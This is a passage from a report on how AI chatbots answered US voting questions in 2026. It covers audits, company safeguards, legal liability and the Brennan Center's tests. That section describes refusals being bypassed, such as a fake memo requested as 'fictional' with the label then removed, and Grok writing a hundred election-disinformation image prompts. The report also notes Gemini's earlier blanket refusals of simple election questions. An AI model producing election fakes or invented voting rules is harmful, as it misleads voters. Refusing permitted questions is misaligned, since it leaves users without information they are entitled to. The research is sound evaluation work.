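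The five answers that mentioned the digits without the fallback are the most worrying, because a voter who had already mailed the ballot might think it was void. The 27 that mentioned neither were less harmful in 2026, when a blank field didn't invalidate a ballot, but they would become much more harmful if Utah dropped the signature check.

For Pennsylvania, the researchers asked one question about forgetting the date and another about mistakes in general. Only the general one was among the four questions with the most errors.

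A likely explanation is that a broad question leads the search to a general page about mail voting, where the exception is missing or far down. The model then has to select which of many true details to include. An audit made up only of direct questions will therefore overestimate how well chatbots do, because a voter who has never heard of the four-digit field can't ask about it.

### Answers without a search

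The models did much worse when they cited no sources. Only about a third of their uncited answers to voter questions were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the uncited answers in Spanish were. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that the model probably relied on its training data in these cases instead of searching the web. They don't report which models most often cited nothing, so part of the difference may come from weaker models skipping the search more often.

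Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) attributes an earlier Claude model's incorrect and outdated voting information to the model's lack of internet access.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) found more striking failures that year when it tested chatbots on voting with a disability. Some answers were wrong about registration deadlines or curbside voting, in which poll workers bring a ballot to the voter's car. Every chatbot in the test invented something at least once, such as a law, a piece of voting equipment or a disability rights organisation.

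Chatbots can miss exceptions to the usual procedure, as they did with Nevada's registration deadline, and disabled voters often rely on such exceptions. In 2026, ISD still found invented details in the answers of newer models with web search.

### What the search finds

Poor sources do little to explain the wrong answers ISD found. Government sites made up 60% of the 9,757 citations in answers to voter questions, and civic nonprofits another 25%. The two most accurate models used very different sources. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's 867 citations, compared with 38% of Gemini's 2,648. Muse Spark was the only model with more than 1% of its citations going to social media, and its answers with those links were wrong about as often as its other answers.

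A chatbot can also have a good source and still give an answer that the source doesn't support. States United cites research commissioned by the New York Times in which Google's AI summaries made claims that their cited sources did not support, at rates between 37% and 56% depending on the model. The research used general questions, so the rate for voting questions may differ.

Source quality matters more for candidates and districts. Schaul and Duncan traced some errors in their voter guides, including the one that put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, to websites that appeared to be AI-generated. Another such site, theballotbrief.com, was among the sources that chatbots cited most. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, told the Post that it draws on official government sources. Chatbots that rely on AI-generated sites can repeat another system's mistakes, and a voter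 who sees two matching answers may take them for independent confirmation.

Lists of candidates pose a different problem because they change as people file and withdraw. Wikipedia supplied 12.3% of the 3,481 links that States United collected and was the most common source for questions about candidates. Almost none of the answers to those questions linked directly to a state election site. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor during the test, and every written answer about that race left someone out. A chatbot could query an official list of candidates when a voter asks, so States United seems too pessimistic in calling this a structural limitation that AI companies can't easily fix.

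Some of the Post's examples had little to do with fast-changing information. ChatGPT told a voter in Missouri about a US Senate race that didn't exist, and Amazon's Alexa listed Senator Chuck Schumer's New York seat as up for election in 2026. Senate terms last six years, so the schedule is predictable. Given a Wyoming address, Claude presented Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as opponents for the US Senate, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

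### From an address to a district

A voter's polling place and congressional district depend on which side of a boundary they live on, so neighbours across the street from each other can have different ones. An official lookup tool matches the voter's address to a point on a map and finds the district or precinct containing that point.

A county may contain several districts, and few web pages list addresses by district. A chatbot without a lookup tool may therefore give the district that its sources most often connect with the town or county. This guess works where the whole county belongs to one district but fails near a boundary.

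In Maryland, Google's AI Mode placed an address from the 4th District in the 5th. It then named Representative Steny Hoyer as a candidate there, though he had announced his retirement in January. A correct district map would have prevented only the first error.

States United argues that no AI platform can match an address to precinct maps in real time, so the only responsible reply is to send the voter to the state's lookup tool. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88% of its answers about polling places, compared with 34% of its answers to other questions. However, a chatbot that could query the state's own database could return the same result as the official tool, as long as the voter gave a full address.

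### Why Spanish answers leave things out

Spanish answers left out more of the details that voters needed, although de la Fuente and colleagues found that they were about as long as the English ones, or longer. Literal translation made some of the Spanish answers harder to follow, for example by confusing polling places with county election offices.

The gap between English and Spanish answers also didn't follow a state's overall accuracy or its share of Spanish speakers. Minnesota had the widest gap, with 77% of English answers accurate and complete but only 50% of Spanish ones. Pennsylvania had the highest English score, at 82%, but scored 57% in Spanish.

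The ISD researchers conclude that the models mostly have the missing information but leave it out. The same models gave these details in English, which supports that conclusion. But some of the details may have come from a web search rather than the model itself. On the separate set of misleading questions, about one in six Spanish answers had no linked sources, compared with roughly 3% of English ones. If the models also searched less often for Spanish voter questions, that would explain some of the omissions.

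The wording of the questions may explain another part. In at least seven of the 150 pairs, the Spanish version left out part of the English question. For example, the English question about mail voting in Michigan included whether voters must request a ballot before every election, while the Spanish one covered only whether they could vote by mail. Two more Spanish questions left out the state's name, though the researchers set the location separately. If the analysts used the same checklist for both versions, a Spanish answer could lose marks for omitting information that only the English question called for.

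This can't explain the whole gap. Even if all nine questions had failed only in Spanish, they would account for 6 of the 16 percentage points. It matters more for the basic question about voting by mail, where accuracy was 35 points lower in Spanish. Two of the ten states had a shortened Spanish version of that question, which could account for up to 20 of those points.

### Which errors can better data or better models fix?

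Comparing models can help identify the cause. If nearly all of them get the same state's rules wrong, the right information is probably hard to find. If only some do, the information is available and the weaker models are failing to use it.

Arizona looks like the first case. No model answered more than 70% of questions there accurately and completely, and only 23 percentage points separated the best from the worst. Better data would help with errors like those about the signature deadline, Minnesota's witness rule, candidate lists and address lookups. Some of the work of improving the data falls to election officials, who can take down old pages and state plainly when a rule has changed.

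Ohio and North Carolina look more like the second case. Scores ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. Better models would help most with conditional rules, details left out of answers to broad questions, omissions in Spanish, and searching when needed. Another page about Utah's four-digit field would do little for a model that already explains the rule when asked directly.

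Accuracy also rose with cost among the five models that ISD tested through an API. An average answer from GPT-5.5 cost $0.175, about ten times as much as one from DeepSeek, and GPT-5.5's answers were far more often complete. De la Fuente and colleagues take this to mean that people who don't pay for subscriptions are more likely to get poor guidance, but their test doesn't show that because they chose models that consumers could use for free, including GPT-5.5. The results suggest that what a company spends on each free answer may affect accuracy, though five models are too few to separate cost from other differences.

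Neither remedy can settle a rule that is still in court. In May, a federal and a state ruling against Pennsylvania's date requirement for mail ballots were both on appeal (Walker, 2026, *Pennsylvania’s mail ballot dating rules have been in flux for years*). In June, the US Supreme Court asked the Trump administration whether the Court should hear the federal case (Chung, 2026, *Supreme Court asks Trump administration views on Pennsylvania mail-in ballot dispute*).

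On 2 December, Sauer, Trainor and colleagues replied for the administration in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, calling the 2025 ruling incorrect and urging the justices to take the case. If the Court reverses the ruling, the old answer could become correct again. But that isn't certain, because the separate state case rests on Pennsylvania's own constitution, as Democracy Docket's *Supreme Court signals it will hear high-stakes case on Pennsylvania mail ballots* explains. Democracy Docket's founder chairs the law firm that represented the plaintiffs in the federal case.

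Other mail-voting rules were in doubt during the 2026 campaign. ISD tested the models in mid-June, while the Supreme Court was considering whether states could count mail ballots that arrive after Election Day. On 29 June it ruled 5 to 4 that they could if voters had mailed them in time, according to 6abc's *Supreme Court allows counting of late-arriving mail-in ballots* (2026). More than half the states allowed this, so the opposite ruling would have made many previously correct answers about deadlines wrong.

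In late August the Supreme Court sided with the Trump administration in a dispute over new mail voting restrictions, which Democratic officials in 23 states had sued to block (Whitehurst and Riccardi, 2026, *Supreme Court Sides With Trump Administration on Mail Voting Restrictions*). Voting had already begun by 14 September, when the Court rejected the restrictions for now (6abc, 2026, *SCOTUS rejects Trump mail ballot restrictions for now ahead of midterms*).

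## What do AI companies do with voting questions, and does it work?

Before the 2024 presidential election, the large AI companies mostly tried to keep voters from relying only on their chatbots. Google went furthest, announcing in December 2023 that its chatbot, then called Bard, would restrict which election questions it answered from early 2024. During that year's campaign, the chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, declined to answer even simple ones. The refusals had ended by June 2026, when Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Gemini was responding to election questions.

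When people asked ChatGPT where or how to vote, OpenAI directed them to CanIVote.org, a site of the National Association of Secretaries of State. OpenAI (2024) counted roughly a million such responses in the month before the election. It did not publish how many voting questions ChatGPT received or how many people followed the link, so nobody outside the company can tell how many voters the referrals reached or helped.

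Anthropic added a pop-up to Claude that linked to TurboVote, a voter information service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. Democracy Works (2024) announced the partnership in February. Anthropic explained that it didn't train its models often enough for them to give real-time information about elections. It also put the model's cutoff date into Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation.

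After President Biden left the race that summer, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, falsely said that the deadline for putting a new candidate on the ballot had passed in several states. Officials from five states, who set these deadlines, complained to Musk in an open letter, according to AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024). They pointed out that other companies sent voters to sites like CanIVote.org. X corrected Grok, but only after the chatbot had repeated the claim for more than a week, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. A filing deadline for candidates isn't strictly a procedural fact, because it doesn't affect how anyone casts a vote, but it is just as easy to check.

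### Official data inside the answer

By the 2026 midterms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all arranged to put official voting data from Democracy Works into their products. They had previously relied on links or refusals. Democracy Works (2026) says its data feed covers voting locations, ballot information, registration and ID requirements, and that its staff check changes with state and local election officials. The feed includes local elections down to school boards, but only in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people, so a voter in a small town could get good information about the race for Congress but none about the town council.

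OpenAI promised the data in May and announced on 20 October that it was live in ChatGPT, along with links to official sites where users can check the details. By then, registration had closed in states that stop taking new voters about a month before election day. Anthropic kept its TurboVote banner and announced in mid-October that it would also add Democracy Works data and live results to Claude, according to *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026), a story in The News International. Google had announced on 9 September that it was adding polling places, registration deadlines and other official data to its AI search products and the Gemini app (Richardson, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, 2026).

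The other large companies published much less. Bernard's June survey found no update from Microsoft for the 2026 elections, although Microsoft had made several commitments before 2024. Meta had published an election statement, but it didn't cover its chatbot, Meta AI. xAI (now called SpaceXAI), which makes Grok, had no clear election policy. Perplexity's 2024 election hub, which was built on Democracy Works data, was no longer active.

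Meta told ABC News that it would prioritise official sources, according to The Daily Wire. Amazon told Schaul and Duncan that Alexa draws on established sources such as the Associated Press, Real Clear Politics and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

| Company | Where its voting information comes from | What it published for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democracy Works data, web search, links to official sites | A detailed statement, updated in October |
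| Anthropic | TurboVote banner, web search, Democracy Works data announced in October | A detailed statement, with test results |
| Google | State and local governments, Democracy Works | A statement covering AI search and Gemini |
| Meta | Official sources, as the company told ABC News | An election statement with nothing on Meta AI |
| Microsoft | "High authority" information, as the company told the Washington Post | No update by June |
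| Amazon | News and reference sites, as the company told the Washington Post | Not part of Bernard's survey |
| SpaceXAI | Not stated | No clear policy by June |

Because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use the Democracy Works feed, a wrong polling place in it could appear in all three, and a voter couldn't catch the error by comparing them. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, objected that the AI companies had turned to a nonprofit funded by George Soros. But the example it gave of the group's material is a plain description of a senator's job, and anyone who distrusts the funding can check a deadline in the feed against the state's own website.

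It is hard to tell how much the new data improved the answers, because none of the midterm audits asked a chatbot the same questions before and after its maker added the data. Schaul and Duncan found serious errors in voter guides from ChatGPT and Claude despite both partnerships, but most of their examples concerned candidates and districts. A feed with the right registration deadline doesn't help if the chatbot never looks up the voter's address, or if it compiles a list of candidates from a web search instead.

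### What the written policies forbid

The companies' rules for users treat lies about voting procedure as a separate category. In 2024 OpenAI banned applications that misrepresent "when, where, or who is eligible to vote". Anthropic bans using Claude to spread misleading information about voting processes (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). According to Richardson, Google's policies ban content that misleads voters about how, when and where to vote. These lists closely resemble the narrow laws that Hasen and Volokh defend, and OpenAI's includes eligibility, the subject that caused trouble for Minnesota's statute.

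OpenAI's 2024 rules went further than a legislature probably could. They also prohibited applications that discourage voting by claiming that a vote is meaningless, which is a political claim and a fairly common one among people who live in safe districts. OpenAI still prohibits "demobilization" in 2026.

The companies want their models to be balanced on political opinion. Anthropic trains Claude to treat different viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and tests whether each model does so before launch. A model scores poorly if it writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for its opposite. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96%. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default and has its own test for political bias.

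Bernard notes that both companies count refusing to discuss certain political topics as a fault in their bias tests. But when ChatGPT sent people with questions about voting procedure to another site, OpenAI presented that as an achievement.

Some rules on political content are also strict, so the distinction between procedure and opinion isn't complete. OpenAI bans political advertising on its platform and the use of its products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. These rules apply even if the message is true. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for everyday writing, translation and internal planning.

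The bans on misleading voters govern how people use the product and don't set a standard for the chatbot's own mistakes. In their 2026 statements, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise reliable information, but none gives an actual or target error rate for answers about voting. Anthropic adds that Claude can make mistakes and that people should verify anything important through official sources.

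### Referrals and bare links

A referral can protect a voter who follows it, even if the answer above it is wrong. States United measured how often ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries gave referrals in early 2026, before either product included any Democracy Works data.

| | Polling-place answers | Answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT mentioned a state election site | 88.2% | 33.6% |
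| ChatGPT linked directly to one | 82.4% | 31.5% |
| Google's written summaries mentioned one | 100% | 50% |
| Google's written summaries linked directly to one | 66.7% | 26.4% |

The polling-place figures come from only about 17 ChatGPT answers and nine Google answers, so ChatGPT's true rate could plausibly be as low as about 64%. That would still be far above its rate for other questions.

The polling-place question didn't include an address, so the obvious reply was to refer the voter to the state's lookup tool. A chatbot can write a full answer to a question about registration or voting by mail, and ChatGPT usually did so without mentioning the state's site. Referrals were therefore most common where the chatbot had no specific answer that could be wrong. A voter who is given an outdated registration deadline needs the official site just as much but is less likely to look for it.

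When Google switched to lists of links in February, the text of the affected answers fell from an average of about 225 words to nine, and the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. Written summaries came back on a few later days that month. In spot checks, searches on other subjects still produced summaries on days when election searches did not.

States United reports that mentions of a state election site fell from 55.6% of Google's answers to zero, which makes the change look worse than it was. Google's answers no longer included a sentence recommending an official site, but the link lists shown in a private browser window contained an average of 1.6 links to state government sites, so a voter could often still reach an official page. The voter now had to pick the right link out of nine or ten, but no longer risked reading a false summary above them.

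The reason for the change is uncertain. When the researchers asked Google's AI, its answer mentioned accuracy, fewer invented answers, publishers' concerns and making search easier to monetise. States United treats this answer as the company acknowledging that money played a part. The answer is weak evidence of that, because a language model can generate a plausible account of its maker's motives without any information about the decision.

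Bernard reports that Google's default search still left out AI text on elections in June, and describes this as the company's old policy. But States United had collected written summaries from Google in autumn 2025 and January 2026, so Google must have relaxed that policy and then tightened it again. In September, Google announced official data for AI summaries. A voter who searched for the same rule four times in a year could have seen three different formats.

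States United recommends a banner outside the generated text, like the one on Claude, because it doesn't depend on the model and stays in place when the format changes. Bernard notes that Claude's banner also warns users that the model's information may be out of date. But people may ignore the banner. Jevin West, the University of Washington researcher, told the Post that disclaimers have limited effect because people don't check official sources afterward, though he considered the separate links below ChatGPT's and Claude's answers a step in the right direction. A company could largely settle whether people ignore its banner by publishing how many click on it.

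### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic published more test results than the other companies did. It wrote 600 prompts to test whether Claude follows its election rules. Claude was supposed to decline the half that were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and help with the half that were legitimate, such as requests for help with campaign content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, failing on one prompt.

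Pairing the requests makes sense because a model that refused everything would score only 50%. But by the rule of three, a model with a perfect record on 300 harmful requests could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. Anthropic also doesn't break the harmful requests down by subject, so the score could hide a weakness on a topic such as false registration deadlines if only a few prompts covered it.

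The models did less well when the misuse unfolded over several turns. Anthropic simulated conversations in which a user builds an influence operation step by step, with fake personas and invented content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of these tests and Opus 4.7 in 94%. These requests were also more complex than the single prompts, which may partly explain the lower scores. Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions once a model is in public use, which should catch some of the remaining cases.

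For the first time, the company also tested whether its models could plan and run such an operation without human help. With refusal training and other safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without those safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks.

In Anthropic's web search test, both models searched the web for more than nine in ten midterm prompts, but this test also mixed voting procedures and election dates with candidates and important races. The three examples that Anthropic prints are all about candidates. The need for current information may be less obvious when someone asks whether a mail ballot needs a witness than when they ask who is running in 2026, and the overall percentages don't show whether Claude searched as often for procedural questions. Failing to search matters because the chatbots in ISD's audit did much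 worse when they cited no sources.

### Fake evidence on request

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested the same kind of safeguard from outside the companies, examining how chatbots handle false claims about elections and whether AI tools will help users spread them.

In one part of the study, the researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and presented six chatbots with false claims drawn from election deniers' social media feeds. All six disputed the claims, even under repeated questioning. Lawrence Norden, a co-author, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that this surprised him because he knew chatbots tend to agree with their users.

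Half of the responses still contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing one election worker, but it also said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. No state requires that, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Some of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had removed, which is a problem for any policy of preferring official sources. Norden had no answer to what chatbots should do if a government agency publishes false election information.

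The researchers then tried to produce disinformation. All the chatbots they asked gave advice on making false content convincing. When the researchers requested a hundred prompts that anyone could paste into an image generator, most of the chatbots refused because this would help spread deceptive material. Grok wrote all hundred, noting that some could lead to civil unrest but that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. In a later run, it wrote the prompts without that remark.

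With those prompts, every image, video or audio tool in the study made some convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive. Several refusals were easy to get around. A slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo but offered one labeled as fictional, and the faster version removed the label on request. Runway's video tool replaced the ballots in a tampering scene with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back.

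The researchers repeated the image tests in October and found that only one of the six generators had become safer (Ahmed and Doyle 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*). ChatGPT now produced cartoons instead of realistic pictures, in line with a change that OpenAI announced that month. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, though Google still adds an invisible one. Meta AI made an image of a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

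Most of these fakes support political claims about fraud. The fake executive order is closer to a false statement about voting procedures, since a voter who believed it might think the rules for mail ballots had changed. The fake raid resembles the Detroit robocalls because it could frighten people away from registering without misstating any rule.

OpenAI's cartoons help against fake evidence, because few people mistake a drawing of a ballot-stuffer for proof, but they do little against false instructions. Douglass Mackey's images worked as advertisements rather than as photographs, and a cartoon inviting people to vote by text would give the same wrong instruction. OpenAI seems aware of this, since its ban on election interference also covers cartoons. To enforce the ban, the company has to detect the false rule in the words, which is harder than changing a picture's style.

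### What changes under pressure

The chatbots were less persistent in refusing to take sides than in rejecting conspiracy theories. When NPR's reporters pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates, initial refusals ended after two or three prompts. Grok recommends candidates with little prompting, according to a San Francisco Standard report that Bernard cites. OpenAI had said after the 2024 election that it worked to keep ChatGPT from recommending candidates, even when users explicitly asked.

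A plausible reason for the difference is that a chatbot can support its answer about rigged machines with court rulings and audits, but has no comparable evidence about which candidate is best. A persistent user can also rephrase the question so that it seems neutral. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat who had 61 candidates for governor to choose from. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. Matching candidates to a voter's values is closer to sorting than to endorsement, but the voter still ends up with a name, which depends on what the chatbot finds about each candidate.

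Companies have also changed their products after public complaints. In 2024 Alexa gave very different answers when asked why to vote for Donald Trump and why to vote for Kamala Harris. Some Alexa devices answered the Trump question with the date of the 2020 election. After Amazon's fix, Alexa declined to promote any party or candidate, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote*.

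Amazon used a similar remedy in October 2026, when it paused Alexa's voter guides. ChatGPT's responses to voter guide requests also appeared to change after the Post contacted OpenAI. Both changes came late in the campaign, when many people had already voted, and Amazon had let Alexa write the guides until reporters tested them.

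## Could the law require chatbots to be accurate about voting?

American laws against deceiving voters rarely apply to a chatbot's own mistakes, because most punish only people who know a statement is false and mean to mislead. A legislature could pass a law requiring chatbots to be accurate, but it would raise serious First Amendment objections. Requiring them to link to an official source would raise fewer.

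### Knowledge and intent

The Code of Virginia section *Communication of false information to registered voter* makes it a misdemeanor to give a registered voter "false information, knowing the same to be false, intended to impede the voter". A prosecutor must therefore prove that the speaker knew the information was false and intended to impede the voter. The law covers only information about the date, time and place of the election, the voter's precinct, polling place or registration status, and the location of certain election offices.

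That list leaves out many of the errors auditors found, such as wrong answers about ID cards, witnesses and the signatures on mail ballots. The law also protects only registered voters, so it doesn't cover a wrong answer to someone asking how to register.

A wrong election date is on the list, but knowledge and intent would still be missing. When Meta's Muse Spark gave 4 November as Election Day, Meta's employees presumably knew the right date, but nobody there chose the wrong one or saw the answer before it went out. If an election official told the company about the error and it did nothing, a prosecutor could argue that it knew from that point on, but would still have to show that it wanted to keep people from voting.

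These laws can apply to a user who has a chatbot write a message telling the other party's supporters to vote on Wednesday. Virginia's law covers communication "by any means", so it doesn't matter who or what drafted the text. Minnesota Legislature's *Intimidation and Interference with the Voting Process; Penalties* also covers anyone who intentionally helps another person break the law, though a company whose chatbot wrote the message would seldom have meant to help. The chat log could make a case against the user easier to prove than the one against Douglass Mackey, since a user who types "say Wednesday, and make it look official" leaves a written record of what they knew and wanted.

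New Jersey has gone further by enacting a new voting rights act, which the Governor's Office announced in July 2026. An earlier draft covered people who "knowingly" used a deceptive communication that interferes with voting. The New Jersey Legislature's *John R. Lewis Voter Empowerment Act of New Jersey* (2026), the text that a Senate committee approved days before the signing, replaces "knowingly" with "reckless disregard for the truth". It doesn't require an intent to mislead, and it covers the time, place and manner of an election as well as eligibility. The attorney general and private plaintiffs can sue, according to the State of New Jersey.

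Whether this applies to AI companies depends on what "reckless" means. In defamation law, it usually means that the speaker had serious doubts about the particular statement. A company that knows one answer in ten is wrong doesn't necessarily doubt any particular answer. The company would be in a weaker position if officials had reported a specific error and it had been slow to fix the problem, as X was with Grok's false ballot deadlines.

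### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

If a chatbot's output isn't speech, a legislature could regulate wrong answers much as it regulates faulty products. The best-known ruling on whether it is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory".

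The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The mother's lawyers replied that words are speech only if a person means to express something by them. They cited an old case about a talking cat, according to the National Constitution Center, in which the judges declined to let the owners assert the cat's free-speech rights because "Blackie can clearly speak for himself". The company called this comparison "misplaced".

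Judge Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. For voting questions, that right matters more than whether the chatbot has anything to express, because a voter has the same interest in learning the registration deadline either way. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls her ruling on speech a "punt". The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any appeals court had decided the question.

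Other courts may disagree with Conway. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts her ruling with one by a Georgia state court, which suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that it is speech, and that the alternative is worse because the government could then decide which answers AI may give. This danger is greatest for political claims, such as how common mail-voting fraud is, but a court that treated all output as a product would expose those answers to government control too. The dispute continued in October 2026, when a widow told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI from her lawsuit over a mass shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

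Legislators would therefore be wise to assume that courts will give chatbot answers at least some protection.

### Who wrote the answer?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post. A court can't treat the service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". If a user posts the wrong election date on Facebook, a voter can't sue Meta for publishing it. That protection may not apply when Meta's own chatbot composes the wrong date, because it is hard to identify another provider.

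Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it doesn't cover content that a chatbot creates, Reason reports. Volokh and Bambauer agree in *Can AI Libel You?*. A Daily Journal article points out that no court had explicitly extended the protection to generative AI, though its author represents a man suing Google over a chatbot's statements. Character.AI didn't raise Section 230 in one lawsuit over its chatbot, according to Fortune (2025).

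The nearest rulings concern social media. Crowell &amp; Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that a federal court in California let a site keep its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. The same court found that Meta might lose protection if its AI tools helped create an advertisement, depending on how much they contributed. Munger, Tolles &amp; Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges are becoming more reluctant to dismiss such cases at the outset.

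Web retrieval makes the question harder. Google's lists of links in February 2026 consisted of other people's pages, which is the kind of content Section 230 was written to cover. A chatbot that displayed a polling place exactly as it appears in the Democracy Works feed would also have a good argument for protection. But when ChatGPT repeated the wrong congressional district from myvotega.com, OpenAI's system wrote the sentence using the website's error, so either side could argue that the law supports it. A deadline that a chatbot invents has no outside source. If courts follow these distinctions, companies will have a legal reason to show official data unaltered instead of paraphrasing it.

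### Could a misinformed voter sue?

Even without Section 230's protection, a company is liable only if the voter has a valid legal claim. Defamation is the most developed kind of claim against chatbot makers. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge in July denied Google's motion to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false accusations by its chatbot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation rules and postponed the new questions about AI. But defamation doesn't cover a wrong closing time for the polls, because that error doesn't damage anybody's reputation.

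Negligence fits better. The voter would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused a harm that the law compensates. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a similar claim, in which a pastor says inaccurate medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A chatbot's mistake could also delay a voter past a deadline, but the pastor alleges a physical injury. Negligence law mostly compensates people for injuries, damaged property and some financial losses, which don't include a lost vote.

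It is also unclear whether AI companies owe voters a duty of care. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms, holding that the publisher had no duty to check the guide's accuracy. AI companies would surely cite that case. A voter could reply that Putnam hadn't written the book, whereas a chatbot's maker built the system that wrote the answer. The company would then point to its warning that users should check important information, and the voter would need to explain why relying on the answer was still reasonable.

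Few people would sue over one vote, so regulators are more likely to bring a case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could base a deception claim on what a company promises about its chatbot instead of on the wrong answer. If a company advertised dependable voting information while its own tests showed frequent errors, the advertisement might be deceptive, and, as Georgetown Law notes, governments can regulate misleading advertising. This would largely avoid the dispute over whether chatbot output is speech. But the companies' promises are vague and usually come with a warning about mistakes. An unfairness claim would have a different weakness, since it requires an injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid, and voters can check an official site.

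CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, not answers about voting. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June over alleged deceptive practices.

### A duty to be accurate or a duty to link

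Suppose a state fined AI companies for every false answer about when, where or how to vote. If the answers are protected speech, the fine punishes speech because of its content, so strict scrutiny would probably apply. The reasons for punishing deliberate lies about voting would only partly justify the fines, because without a knowledge requirement the law would also punish honest mistakes. To avoid the fines, a company might block all voting questions, including the large majority that its chatbot answers correctly.

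A state could reduce this problem by penalising a company only if it failed to correct a specific error after an election official reported it, because the company would then know about the mistake. But the law would let officials, many of them partisan, demand changes to what a chatbot tells voters. It would need a quick way to challenge a demand when a voting rule was in dispute. Officials can already report errors without such a law. Georgetown Law's fact sheet says that companies may act on these reports as long as officials don't pressure them.

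A duty to link would require the chatbot to add a line below its answer, such as the address of the state's election site, without changing the answer itself. This is much closer to counterspeech, which the *Alvarez* plurality preferred to punishment. It would also change what many voters see, since chatbots often omit such links.

Requiring a chatbot to link to a state's voting website would still be compelled speech, because the state would be making a company publish something. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court set a lenient standard for laws that make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services. A link to a state website is factual, but it concerns the state's services. In 2018 the Court refused to apply the lenient standard to a California law that made pregnancy centres post a notice about state-funded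 services, including abortion. Polling hours are far less controversial than abortion, but an AI company could raise the same objection, particularly if a state's site contained disputed claims about fraud.

Even under strict scrutiny, a requirement to link to the state's voting site has a better chance of surviving than a requirement to be accurate. A judge would ask whether the state could protect voters while restricting less speech. A company challenging an accuracy requirement could argue that the state should have required a link instead. If the state required only a link, the company would have to argue that the state's own publicity was enough, which is harder when voters are asking the chatbot instead of visiting the state's site.

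### A label instead of a standard

No American law appears to require chatbots to answer voting questions accurately. The Brennan Center found in 2024 that state AI laws on elections dealt almost entirely with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video.

A New Jersey bill, A4729, would require chatbots to disclose clearly that their election information comes from generative AI before giving it to voters. The rule would cover election dates, eligibility, registration, mail ballots, polling places, vote counting and candidates, according to National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). The fine would be $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for each later one. LegiList's *A 4729* (2026) shows that the bill had reached the Assembly's appropriations committee by May.

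This bill would require a chatbot to label its answer, but the chatbot could give the wrong election date and still comply. The label would do little for people who open ChatGPT, since they already know they are using AI. It could help voters who get an answer from a campaign's chatbot or a local information site. The label also fits the lenient rule on compelled speech better than a link does, because it describes the company's own product.

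### The European approach

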